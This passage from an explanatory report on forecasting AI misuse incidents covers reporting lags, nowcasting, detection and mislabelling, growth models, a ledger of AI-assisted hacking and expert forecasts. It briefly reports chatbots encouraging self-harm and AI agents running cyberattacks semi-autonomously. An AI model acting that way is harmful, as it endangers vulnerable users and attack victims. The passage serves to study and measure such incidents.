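| Five state-linked hacking groups using ChatGPT | Not disclosed | 14 February 2024 |

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that databases add their own delay, as a report can take days, weeks or even months to enter one. The OECD avoids some of this delay by using software that looks for clusters of news articles about the same event, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains, but the monitor still can't find a case until journalists have reported it.

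### Cases that come out in batches

Developers tend to publish misuse cases in batches. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers operations that the company disrupted over about nine months. If it disrupted them at an even pace, the average case was published nearly five months after the disruption, and longer still after the attackers began. Google Threat Intelligence Group published a similar periodic report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), two days before Anthropic's, and the next edition of the Tracker on 16 November. A chart of cases by publication date would therefore show a spike in the second week of September even if misuse did not rise that week.

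Batches can also lead to double counting. One of Anthropic's cases is a Russian espionage operation that stole data from hotel guests. Microsoft had described part of the method in July under a different name. Someone compiling a list from headlines could easily count the operation twice, in two different months.

The five state-linked entries for February 2024 in *AI Hacking Incidents* come from OpenAI's announcement *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). OpenAI reported closing accounts that belonged to two Chinese groups and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia, but didn't say when any of them had used ChatGPT, so the ledger dates these cases by month of publication. Its one entry for January 2024, five for February and none for March may therefore not reflect a real burst of hacking followed by a lull.

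The yearly totals are just as sensitive to when the groups were active. If all five had been at work in 2023, the ledger would show entries rising from 10 in 2023 to 22 in 2024, about a twofold increase instead of a more than fivefold one.

Other entries use the date of the act. The ledger places the ransomware seller who relied on Claude in January 2025, before any of the three misuse reports that Anthropic published that year. Other databases also mix dates of acts with dates of disclosure. Anthropic exposed a Chinese espionage campaign that had used its Claude Code tool, and the OECD's entry, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), is dated 13 November 2025, when the news broke. The AI Incident Database gives the same date on its page *AI agent systems*. A forecaster estimating a monthly rate should re-date such cases where possible,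 and otherwise use periods long enough to include both the act and the disclosure.

### Why the latest months look quiet

Suppose that 12 incidents happen every quarter and take an average of six months to become public. Suppose also that these lags follow an exponential distribution, meaning that an unpublished incident has the same chance of coming out next month however long it has already waited. At the end of a year, about 10 incidents from the first quarter would be public, 9 from the second, 6 from the third and 3 from the fourth. A chart of these counts would show misuse falling sharply even though the actual rate had stayed constant.

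An incident appears in the record only if its reporting delay is shorter than the time since it happened, so recent incidents are more likely to be missing. Statisticians call this right truncation. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they plot cases by the day patients fell ill. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) describes the resulting counts as biased downwards and defines nowcasting, in the narrow sense, as estimating the cases that have occurred but are not yet in the data. Insurers must also set money aside for claims that customers have not filed yet, which they call "incurred but not reported".

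The basic correction divides each month's count by the share of incidents that normally become public in the time since that month. If 40 percent of incidents are public after three months, 8 recorded cases from three months ago give an estimate of 20. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari and Dallal, 2022) applied this method to American cyber incidents. The raw counts fell in the most recent years, but the corrected counts had been rising since 2016, which matched what insurers were seeing. Reporting can lag by years, as in the paper's example of a breach at the hotel company Marriott that began in 2014 and became public in 2018.

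Estimating the lags is the difficult part, because the same truncation distorts them. Recent incidents with long reporting lags are still missing, so the incidents on record have disproportionately short ones. In the example with a six-month average lag, the incidents visible from the past year have an average lag of 2.9 months. An analyst who used that figure as the true average would conclude that 77 percent of the year's incidents had been reported, when only 57 percent had. Sangari and Dallal correct for this by starting with the longest lags, which can be observed only in old incidents, and working back to the short ones, adjusting at each step for incidents still missing.

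The two researchers found that discovery lags formed two humps instead of one smooth curve. Organisations discovered between 8 and 18 percent of incidents almost at once, and the rest took much longer. The lags also changed over time, with the average for the quick group rising from under 60 days until early 2016 to about 140 days in early 2018. This makes the method less reliable, because it uses old lags to correct new counts. When the researchers checked their corrections against counts made a year later, the 2017 corrections were too low for the most recent months and the 2018 ones were mostly too high.

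### How much nowcasting improves a count

Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, tested a model that estimates how many American data breaches have happened but not yet been reported. They used only data that was public at the end of 2022, then compared the model's estimate with the breaches reported by the end of 2023. The model lets the number of breaches rise or fall over time but assumes the same expected pattern of reporting delays in every month. The paper gives monthly figures as insurance claims at a flat $4.35 million per breach, so the counts below are those figures divided by $4.35 million.

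| Month of the breach | Public by 31 December 2022 | Nowcast | Public within a year of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 136 | 184 | 162 |
| October 2022 | 74 | 139 | 129 |
| November 2022 | 71 | 155 | 146 |
| December 2022 | 155 | 265 | 272 |

The raw counts available on New Year's Eve made it look as if breaches had nearly halved between September and October. For the whole year, the raw count was 22 percent below the eventual figure, while the nowcast was 2 percent above it. The model's average error in predicting unreported breaches was 2.3, compared with 14.4 for the chain-ladder method. That method, the standard tool among insurers, assumes that each month's count will grow by the same proportions as earlier months' counts did.

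The model leaves out breaches that take more than a year to surface, so it would have missed the Marriott breach. The paper also gives its six-year sample as 859 incidents, although its figures for 2022 alone add up to 1,681, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. The direction of the result is still believable because the raw counts leave out so many incidents.

AI incident databases have far fewer cases to learn from. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied nowcasting to the AI Incident Database and found that reporting lags varied widely by type of harm. Self-driving car incidents were reported after an average of 170 days, while the median lag for deepfake incidents since 2021 was one day. (An average and a median aren't directly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise the average a lot.) An analyst therefore shouldn't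 use the lag for deepfake scams to correct a count of violent plots. Sean McGregor, a co-author of the paper, directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database. His slides for a May 2026 workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, describe nowcasting AI incidents as possible but "super hard".

### The correction for a small count

With four incidents, dividing each month's count by a share makes little sense, because most months have no incidents at all. It is easier to correct the exposure. Let F(a) be the chance that an incident is public by the time it is a months old, and cut the past T months into short slices of length da. A slice that lies a months back contains an incident with chance λ da, and that incident is visible with chance F(a). The chance of a visible incident in the slice is therefore λF(a) da. If the lags are independent of one another, the visible incidents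 form a Poisson process of their own, with a lower rate in recent months. Statisticians call it a thinned process. Adding up the slices gives

expected visible incidents = λ × ∫₀ᵀ F(a) da = λ × T × q

where q is the average of F(a) over the period, or the share of the period's incidents that are already public. The gamma formula for updating a rate works as before, except that the analyst adds T × q to the exposure instead of T. For exponential lags with an average of m months, F(a) is 1 − exp(−a/m), and

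q = 1 − (m/T) × (1 − exp(−T/m))

If incidents are reported after six months on average and the record covers twelve months, the expected share reported so far, q, is 1 − 0.5 × 0.865, or 57 percent. An analyst who sees four incidents from the past year would estimate that about seven happened (4/0.57).

The estimate of seven is the middle of a range. With the scale-invariant prior, there is a 10 percent chance that every incident has been reported and a 5 percent chance that eight or more have not. The assumed reporting lag matters at least as much.

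| Average lag | Share of the past year's incidents already public | Incidents implied by four on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 4.4 |
| 3 months | 75% | 5.3 |
| 6 months | 57% | 7.0 |
| 12 months | 37% | 10.9 |
| 24 months | 21% | 18.8 |

These figures assume that incidents happen at a steady rate. If incidents are doubling every year, more of them are recent, so the share reported so far falls to 52 percent at a six-month reporting lag. Four reported incidents would then imply nearly eight in total.

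The estimate also depends on how the lags are distributed around their average. Suppose half of all cases come out within days, as in Las Vegas, and the other half take exactly a year, roughly as in Florida. The average lag is still six months, but now half of the past year's incidents are known, so four known incidents imply eight in total. Each month is missing the same share of its incidents, so a chart of known incidents by month doesn't tail off at the end, and readers can't tell from it that any are missing.

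For the analyst with three incidents in two years, a six-month reporting lag reduces the exposure from 2 years to 1.5, so the estimated rate rises from 1.5 incidents a year to 2. With the Jeffreys prior, her forecast of at least one incident next year rises from 76 to 83 percent. The correction has a much smaller effect when the record is long compared with the lag. With the same lag, four years without a massacre planned with AI count as 3.5, which raises the time-invariant Laplace forecast from 20 to 22 percent.

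Incidents disclosed in batches don't have independent reporting lags. When one report releases a dozen cases, the analyst's count depends heavily on whether she looked the day before or the day after it was published. The visible count therefore varies more than a Poisson count would, and her range should be wider than the formula gives. If a developer's next report is a few weeks away, waiting for it may improve the forecast more than any adjustment.

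### Cases that nobody detects

Waiting doesn't help with incidents that never become public. A comparison by Abraham and colleagues shows how large that group can be for self-driving cars. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state's records list up to 22 collisions a month, while the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press, lists no more than four incidents a month. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months didn't produce a significant match either. Late reporting therefore can't explain most of the gap, and many collisions evidently never made the news.

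Let p be the detection probability, the chance that an incident is ever recognised and published as AI misuse. Once the late reports are in, the expected count over a period T is

λ × p × T

and the data can determine only the product λ × p. One analyst might believe that there are 10 incidents a year and that 40 percent come to light. Another might believe that there are 40 and that 10 percent do. Both expect four on record each year, so every possible record fits the two views equally well, and a century of counts would leave their disagreement where it started.

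A forecast of how many AI-assisted plots will be public knowledge by the end of 2028 needs only the product of the incident rate λ and the detection probability, as long as detection stays about the same. An estimate of total harm needs λ itself. The detection probability is also likely to be higher for larger events. Everyone would notice an attack that killed a hundred people, although the chatbot's role might go undiscovered, while the police might never hear about a failed fraud attempt.

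A second list of incidents can help estimate the total. If one list has 20 incidents, another has 15, and 10 appear on both, then the second list contains half of the first list's cases. That suggests it contains about half of all cases, so the total is about 30. This method requires the lists to be independent, and AI incident lists mostly aren't. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both draw heavily on news, so a case on one is likely to be on the other, which makes the estimated total too low.

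Developers' own figures give a little evidence of how many incidents go unreported. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, whereas the ledger has 80 entries for all of 2025 from all developers and security firms. Although several accounts may have belonged to one person and some users may have harmed nobody, Anthropic clearly catches far more misuse than it writes up. It describes the cases in its September report as its most notable and novel. The published record therefore probably exaggerates the share of attacks in which AI did most of the work, since a threat team would choose to describe those.

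### Cases wrongly labelled as AI misuse

False cases inflate the count, and they distort it most for rare categories. Suppose that 1,000 attacks take place, five of them planned with a chatbot, and that investigators or journalists wrongly attribute 1 percent of the others to AI. That adds about ten false cases, so a list that included all five real ones would have about 15 entries, three times the true number.

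Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, measured errors of this kind in a large collection. Three language models sorted 6,639 security incidents into 20 types of risk, and human reviewers checked samples. Precision, the share of incidents with a label that deserve it, ranged from 93 percent for the best categories to 13 percent for the worst. The study's model then corrects each count for precision and for recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds. In its simplest form the correction is

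true count ≈ labelled count × precision / recall

If a classifier gives 100 incidents a label with 13 percent precision, about 13 are real cases. If it also finds only half of the real cases, the true number is about 26. Low precision on its own lowers the corrected count, and only low recall raises it, although Lambros and Wilson describe their corrections for low-precision categories as upward. Their model also carries the uncertainty about precision and recall into the final estimate, so the possible ranks of some categories span ten or more places.

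The method applies to AI misuse better than its numerical estimates do. All 323 targeted precision checks came from databases of software flaws, and none from the 342 news-based cases, which are closer to the misuse that worries governments. For most categories of news-based cases, the model also had to start from an assumed recall of about 1 percent, which alone multiplies a count by about 100.

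With a handful of incidents, the analyst can judge each case separately. Suppose the only candidate in four years has a 30 percent chance of being real AI misuse. The Jeffreys forecast of an incident next year is 28 percent if the case is counted and 11 percent if it isn't, and weighting the two by the chance that the case is real gives 16 percent. She could do the same with any entry that rests on an attacker's claim, since such claims can be far off. The hackers who breached the education platform Canvas in April 2026 claimed 275 million victims, but public filings confirmed about 18,400, according to *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026).

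### New rules and better detectors

A count can rise because people use AI more, because each use does more harm, or because more of the harm becomes public. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing the trends. If the probability of detecting an incident is the same in both periods, it cancels when you divide one count by the other, so the trend can be accurate even when many incidents go unreported. If that probability changes between the periods, the comparison will be wrong.

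If 20 incidents happen every year and a developer installs a better detector that raises the detection probability from 20 to 60 percent, the recorded count goes from 4 to 12. Anthropic says it has updated the classifiers built into Claude to catch the highest-risk users, so some future growth in its published cases may come from better detection. The count may also fall while attacks continue, because an attacker who switches to a model running on his own computers leaves no logs with any developer.

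A rule that only speeds up reporting can also make incidents appear to surge. Suppose one incident happens each month and becomes public after six months on average, so about six are unreported at any moment. If a new law requires each new incident to be published within two weeks, while the old cases keep emerging at their usual pace, about 17 incidents will become public in the first year instead of 12. The next year about 13 will, and people might credit the law with a decline that never happened. Counting incidents by the date they happened would remove most of this distortion.

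Current laws would have a limited effect on public incident lists. *Scheming in the wild* notes that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the authorities that receive these reports have no duty to publish them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, also impose no duty to publish, and they cover only a few leading developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. A regulator's confidential count could therefore jump while public databases show nothing new, and forecasters with different access would see different trends.

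A single company statement can change incident estimates even more than a law can. Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Using the AI Incident Database, they estimated 2 such conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the twelve matching entries for 2025 described individual people, so the thousands must come from the broader entries, one of which relies on an OpenAI statement about its users.

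Estimates of exposure also have weaknesses. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues could divide incidents by miles driven. The number of incidents was flat and the rate per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall was small enough to be chance. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for deepfakes, so the researchers instead counted users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and adjusted for media attention using Google searches. On that measure, the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count of incidents surged. That date is uncertain because bookmarks measure programmers' interest in the tools, not how many people use them for fraud. When experts' estimates of harm or exposure differ by more than a factor of a hundred, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate at all.

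Following a single source whose methods stay the same can limit these problems. In Stevenson's account of cybercrime in 2026, an insurer's count of organisations named on criminals' leak sites was about 40 percent higher in the first nine months than a year earlier. American authorities published 16 percent fewer data-breach reports in the first half of the year, but only 21 states publish the reports they receive. The leak-site count is incomplete too, because the sites list mainly victims who refused to pay. It would still track the trend in attacks if the share of victims who refuse stayed constant, but it would also rise if more victims refused.

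## Is the rate rising, or does chance only make it look so?

Even a source that never changes its methods will record more incidents in some years than in others. Suppose an analyst has records of one misuse incident last year and four this year, and she wants to know whether the rate has risen.

If the rate was the same in both years, each of the five incidents was as likely to happen in one year as in the other, like five coin tosses with 32 equally likely sequences. Five sequences put exactly four incidents in the second year and one puts all five there. A constant rate therefore produces a split at least this lopsided 6 times in 32, or 19 percent of the time. This is the exact binomial test. Statisticians usually accept a result as evidence of a change only if chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. Four incidents after a year with none just miss, at 6 percent.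 The smallest split that passes is 0 then 5, at 3 percent. (An analyst who would have been equally interested in a fall should double these figures, and then even 0 then 5 fails.)

| Incidents in the first year | Fewest in the second year that pass the 5 percent test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 20 |

If the rate is constant, each incident falls in the second period with probability T₂/(T₁ + T₂), where T₁ and T₂ are the lengths of the two periods. If one incident occurs in two years and four occur in the following year, each of the five had a 1 in 3 chance of falling in the second period, and the probability that at least four would do so is 4.5 percent.

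A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the rate stayed the same. If the true rate tripled from one incident a year to three, the test would detect the change only about 8 percent of the time. With counts of 1 and then 4, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one runs from 0.4 to nearly 200.

A forecaster can use the counts without setting a significance threshold. Given five incidents in total, the chance of seeing one in the first period and four in the second is about 40 percent if the rate tripled and 16 percent if it stayed constant. If she had given a tripling a 30 percent chance beforehand and a constant rate 70 percent, she should now give the tripling 52 percent.

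That calculation is valid only if she chose the comparison before looking at the data. Suppose she follows ten kinds of misuse, each with five incidents over two years and a constant rate. There is a 27 percent chance that at least one of them has no incidents in the first year and five in the second, and people will write about that one.

### Rates that change over time

To forecast from a rising count, the analyst needs a model of how the rate changes. In one common model the rate grows by the same percentage every year:

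λ(t) = λ₀ × exp(gt)

Here g sets the speed, and the rate doubles every 0.693/g years. In another, the rate grows as a power of the time since the record began:

λ(t) = c × tᵇ

With b = 0 the rate is constant, with b = 1 it grows by the same amount every year, and with b = 2 it grows as the square of time. A third model, the break model, has one constant rate before some date, such as the release of a more capable AI model, and another after it. Analysts usually fit the exponential and break models with Poisson regression, which assumes that each period's count follows a Poisson distribution and finds the parameters that make the observed counts most probable.

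An invented record has seven incidents in four years, in months 10, 20, 30, 36, 40, 44 and 47. The incidents appear to be speeding up. The table shows each model's forecast, with the break at month 24. Its last column shows the chance that a constant rate would produce incidents at least this bunched towards the end.

| Model | Expected incidents next year | Expected in the fifth year from now | Chance of this pattern at a constant rate |
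|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1.75 | 1.75 | |
| Break at month 24 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 23% |
| Power of time (b = 1) | 3.9 | 7.4 | 6% |
| Exponential (doubles every 1.2 years) | 6.0 | 59 | 5.4% |

None of the three models with a rising rate fits significantly better than the constant-rate model at the 5 percent level, but their forecasts for the fifth year differ by a factor of more than twenty.

The number of incidents needed to rule out a constant rate depends on how steep the change is. The counts below give an 80 percent chance of rejecting a constant rate at the 5 percent level.

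| True pattern | Incidents needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| Break halfway through the record, rate doubles | 60 |
| Break halfway, rate triples | 23 |
| Break halfway, rate rises tenfold | 8 |
| Exponential growth, rate doubles over the whole record | 160 |
| Exponential, rate quadruples over the record | 40 |
| Exponential, rate rises sixteenfold over the record | 11 |
| Rate grows in proportion to time | 15 |
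| Rate grows as the square of time | 7 |

A short list of violent plots can therefore reveal a very large increase in their rate, but not a doubling. Distinguishing between models of a rising rate takes many more incidents than rejecting a constant rate.

Breaks in the rate need extra care because the analyst has to pick the date. Developers now release models so often that nearly any burst of incidents comes soon after a release. A break counts as evidence if the analyst named the release beforehand and said what she expected it to do. If she searches for the date that fits best, a test with a nominal 5 percent false positive rate will find breaks in constant rates far more often than that.

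Abraham and colleagues used two methods that look for breaks automatically. For deepfakes, they used an algorithm that cuts a series wherever the better fit outweighs a penalty for each extra cut. It gives specific dates but no probabilities. For self-driving cars, they used a hidden Markov model, which treats each month as belonging to one of several unseen states and estimates the probability of each. They had 75 incidents over 128 months, and 57 percent of the months had none. The data were too sparse to determine the number of states, so they chose six to match the phases they had already defined, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated". They concluded that no such model could determine the phase by itself and left that decision to a panel of experts.

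### More misuse or more users

A rising rate per year may only mean that more people use AI. The binomial test can account for this if the analyst measures exposure, such as the number of users, instead of time. Suppose the number of chatbot users doubled between the two years. Each incident then had a 2 in 3 chance of falling in the second year, even if users were no more dangerous than before. A split of 1 then 4 would be unsurprising, because the chance of at least four of the five incidents falling in the second year is 46 percent. The chance of all five doing so rises from 3 to 13 percent.

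In a regression, the analyst adds the logarithm of exposure as a fixed term, called an offset:

ln(expected count) = a + gt + ln(exposure)

Now g measures growth in incidents per unit of use. The fixed term assumes that doubling use doubles incidents. She could estimate that relationship instead, but AI use has risen over time, so she can't separate the effect of use from the effect of time with only a few yearly counts.

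Mengesha and colleagues sort harms into four categories by the trends in use and in harm per use. A harm is escalating if harm per use is rising and use is not falling, and mitigating if use is growing but harm per use is not. If harm per use is rising while use shrinks, the harm is concentrating among fewer people, and if neither is growing, it is receding. The analyst attaches an uncertainty factor to each estimate, and a simulation shows how often the result falls in each category. Trends within about 5 percent of zero count as unclassifiable. Their rule of thumb is that a trend must be at least as large as the uncertainty around it to be classified. For example, a 2.5-fold rise in incidents can't be classified if exposure might have grown anywhere from 1.5-fold to 4-fold.

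The right measure of exposure depends on who commits the harm. Miles driven work for self-driving cars because every mile carries a risk of a crash. For bombings, the total number of chatbot users is a poor denominator, since nearly all of them would never plan one, and the millions who joined last year may differ from the early adopters. A better denominator is the number of people who are planning violence regardless of AI, multiplied by the share who consult a chatbot. Because that share can't exceed 100 percent, AI-assisted attacks could rise fast for a few years but would then have to level off, unless AI also creates new attackers.

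For hacking, a closer measure is the number of accounts used for malicious activity. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 percent of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026 had been used to write malware, and 6.5 percent to help users move around inside networks they had already entered. With a second year of figures compiled the same way, a forecaster could tell a rise in the number of malicious users from a rise in how dangerous they are, though better detection would also raise the number of bans.

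*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that AI incidents have fallen relative to AI use. Its incident index combines the AI Incident Database with company disclosures and reports to child-protection and European online-safety systems. The paper argues that some of these sources inflate the index, for example when several users report the same incident, so the true decline should be steeper. But it also says that the dominant bias in the AI Incident Database is probably growing underreporting, as journalists lose interest in routine cases. That would make incidents per use appear to fall even if AI had not become safer.

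Abraham and colleagues used Google searches to adjust their deepfake counts for media attention. This works if attention drives reports, but real attacks also make people search, so the adjustment may remove part of the rise it is meant to reveal.

### When one incident leads to another

The tests so far assume that incidents are independent. If two campaigns produced all five of this year's incidents, the analyst has only two independent events, none last year and two this year. Even if the rate hasn't changed, two events would both fall in the second year a quarter of the time. Copycats and shared tools have a similar effect. Miessler found that 26 attacker groups had used 14 open-source hacking agents in real operations, so the release of one good tool can set off attacks by groups that have never been in contact.

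Clustering makes counts vary more than a Poisson process would, which statisticians call overdispersion. The usual replacement is the negative binomial distribution. It has an average m like the Poisson, but its variance is

m + m²/k

where a small k means strong clustering. A Poisson distribution whose rate varies according to a gamma distribution has exactly this form. The forecasts from a gamma prior were therefore negative binomial too, but there the extra spread came from not knowing a constant rate, and a longer record would shrink it. Spread from clustering remains however long the record gets.

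Self-exciting models, also called Hawkes models, describe the clustering directly:

λ(t) = μ + Σ n × h(t − tᵢ)

Incidents that no earlier incident triggered occur at the background rate μ. Each past incident, at time tᵢ, raises the rate for a while, and h describes how that effect is spread over the following days or months. Each incident directly triggers n others on average, and those trigger more, so the average cluster has 1/(1 − n) incidents. Over long periods, the variance of the incident count is 1/(1 − n)² times its average. If n is 0.5, the average cluster has two incidents and the variance is four times the Poisson value.

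Suppose the analyst expects three incidents next year. The table compares a Poisson forecast with a negative binomial one that has the same average and four times the variance.

| Next year, with three incidents expected | Independent incidents | Clustered incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of none | 5% | 25% |
| Chance of eight or more | 1% | 10% |
| 90 percent range | 1 to 6 | 0 to 10 |

When incidents cluster, quiet years and terrible years both become more likely, so either kind is weaker evidence about the underlying rate than it seems.

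Seismologists use self-exciting models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Schoenberg expected terrorist attacks to cluster too, and noted that researchers had also applied the models to violent crime in the United States. Ross and Markwick fitted a model of this kind to RAND's daily death totals, and its success supports Schoenberg's expectation. But Ross and Markwick had decades of attacks to fit, and nobody could estimate n from a handful of AI-assisted plots. Yearly counts of 1, 0, 4 and 1 have a variance twice their average, which looks like clustering, but independent incidents at a constant rate would produce at least that much variation 18 percent of the time.

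A burst of incidents may be a cluster or the start of a higher rate, and these lead to different forecasts. With a background rate of one incident a year and n of 0.4, the long-run average is 1.7 a year. If four incidents then happen within a month, the self-exciting model forecasts about 4.3 for the following year and 1.7 for the year after. A break model would keep the rate high until further evidence lowered it. The difference hardly matters for decisions about the next few months, but an agency deciding whether to hire permanent staff should wait to see whether the burst fades.

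### The ledger of AI-assisted hacking

The yearly counts in *AI Hacking Incidents* are large enough for these tests. The 2026 pace of about 200 attacks a year is 2.5 times the 2025 total. If the rate had not changed, 2026 would have had about 120 of the two years' 257 attacks by mid-November, with a standard deviation of 8. It had 177, which is seven standard deviations higher, so chance can't explain the difference. Ordinary clustering can't either, since the attacks would have to come in batches of about 19 to make such a difference unremarkable. If the attacks are independent, the 95 percent range for the increase is 1.9-fold to 3.3-fold.

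That leaves changes in what people notice, publish and collect. Reporting lag makes the rise look smaller, because the latest months are the least complete. Hindsight makes it look larger, because Miessler built the ledger over a few weeks in autumn 2026 and had to find the attacks of 2023 and 2024 through old reports, written when fewer investigators were looking for signs of AI. The count of five for 2023 is probably the least reliable in the series.

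The growth is also uneven. Attacks in which AI only assisted a human rose 1.7-fold, from 67 in 2025 to a yearly pace of about 111 in 2026. Attacks that AI ran, alone or semi-autonomously, rose sevenfold, from 13 to a pace of about 90. A general increase in publicity would have raised both by a similar factor. Investigators may have become more inclined to describe attacks as AI-run, but they would have had to do so very often to explain a gap this wide.

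It is therefore fairly clear that the rate is rising, but the shape of the growth is unclear because two models fit about equally well. A Poisson regression with exponential growth gives a 2.9-fold increase each year and expected counts of 9, 25, 72 and 183, against the actual 5, 27, 80 and 177. A model in which the rate grows as a power of time since January 2023, with exponent b = 2.4, gives 3, 27, 90 and 169.

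| Forecast from the ledger | 2027 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 pace continues | 200 | 200 |
| Power of time | 370 | 1,700 |
| Exponential growth | 600 | 40,000 |

With 289 attacks on record, the forecast for next year is uncertain by a factor of three and the forecast for 2031 by a factor of 200. A ledger of published reports also could not reach the figure of 40,000, because nobody would write up that many attacks individually.

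### The British warning

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, but gave no numbers (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agent software written to test defences. The agency attributed the spread to freely available tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

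Nobody outside the NCSC can run the test without numbers. If the agency had seen three such attacks in the twelve weeks before September, it would need to see ten in the next twelve to pass. Its count of all serious incidents would be easier to judge. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), NCSC chief executive Richard Horne put that count earlier in 2026 at four nationally significant incidents a week, roughly steady since the previous October. At that rate, twelve weeks should bring 48 incidents, and about 61 would be enough to show a rise. The agency could publish that comparison without identifying any victim.

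There are still reasons to believe the statement. The agency sees reports that never reach the press, and it named a mechanism. Martin also reports that the FBI had issued a warning about the tool that the NCSC sees most. But the dominance of one tool suggests that the attacks are clustered, and they may fall off once defenders learn to block it. The NCSC also says that these tools are noisy and easy to detect, so a switch from quiet human hackers to agents would raise the number of detected attacks faster than the number of actual attacks.

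The agency was also expecting a rise. Three weeks earlier, Horne had warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Woollacott, 2026, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*). Staff who expect more AI-assisted attacks will look harder for AI in the attacks they investigate. This evidence should raise a forecaster's estimate for the next few months, but it doesn't provide a growth rate to extrapolate.

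### A forecast of a 6- to 11-fold increase

Few people have tried to forecast AI incidents statistically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of such incidents nascent, although forecasting is established practice in other safety fields. One team that tried won a forecasting hackathon in 2025. It used the AI Incident Database, which includes accidents and faulty systems as well as misuse, and forecast that the yearly number of recorded incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold within five years.

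The team fitted a Poisson regression to the yearly totals, with a break in the trend at 2021 and extra weight on recent years. They then simulated many possible futures, using negative binomial variation to allow for overdispersion. The median forecast rose about 45 percent a year, from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030. The 90 percent range for 2030 was roughly 1,250 to 2,500.

The headline multiple depends on the starting point. The team divided the 2030 range by 215, their count for 2024. Dividing by their forecast for 2025 instead gives a 4- to 8-fold increase. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has since put the 2025 total at 362, which makes the increase 3.5- to 7-fold.

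So far the forecasts have been too low. When the team hid the latest data and predicted one year ahead, they forecast 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024, but the true counts were 98, 149 and 215. Their forecast of 302 for 2025 used part of that year's data and was still 17 percent below Stanford's figure. For 2026 they forecast 438. The AI Incident Database had about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and by September 2026 its front page showed number 1697, which implies about 500 additions in eleven months, though some of those incidents happened in earlier years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the totals for past years keep changing, so part of the shortfall comes from later additions.

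The three test years give the model only weak support. Its average error was smaller than that of a simple extrapolation of recent growth, 15.7 incidents against 26.4, but the simple method was closer in 2022 and 2023, and the whole advantage came from 2024. The team also adjusted the width of their forecast ranges until all three years fell inside. Ranges that contain the true count only 70 percent of the time would still contain all three years about a third of the time. The test also covered forecasts one year ahead, whereas the headline forecast is for five years ahead, where the choice of growth curve matters much more.

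The 2030 range is too narrow for that reason. The database's total rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If it keeps adding 129 a year, it will record about 1,000 incidents in 2030. If it keeps growing by 55 percent a year, it will record about 3,300. Both figures extrapolate the latest change, and they fall on opposite sides of the team's range. The team's method also stops the forecast from falling, so its simulations could not include a lasting decline. The team acknowledged that growth would probably level off once most people had adopted AI, but the model does not account for this.

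The model forecasts the number of entries in a database, and the team noted that one person had compiled half of the reports. A change in that person's working hours could alter the trend. The forecast for misuse, which includes fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, rises from 83 incidents in 2024 to 691 in 2030. That eightfold rise could happen even if the number of violent attacks planned with a chatbot stayed the same. Someone budgeting for the staff who process reports could reasonably use the one-year forecast, with a wider range and an upward correction for its past errors. A police force would have to model violent plots separately, but would have too few cases to fit any of these growth curves.

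## How accurate have forecasts of rare attacks been?

When a danger has produced too few cases to fit a curve, governments usually ask experts for a probability. Most of these forecasts are too vague or too recent to check, but two American ones covered periods that ended years ago. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of weapons specialists about the following five and ten years, and in 2008 a commission created by Congress issued a warning about the following five years.

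### The Lugar survey

Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists, received 85 replies, and published the results in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). He asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within five years and within ten. The average answers were 16.4 and 29.2 percent, and the medians were 10 and 20 percent. The specialists disagreed widely. Of the 82 who answered the five-year question, six put the chance at or near zero and nine put it at 50 percent or more.

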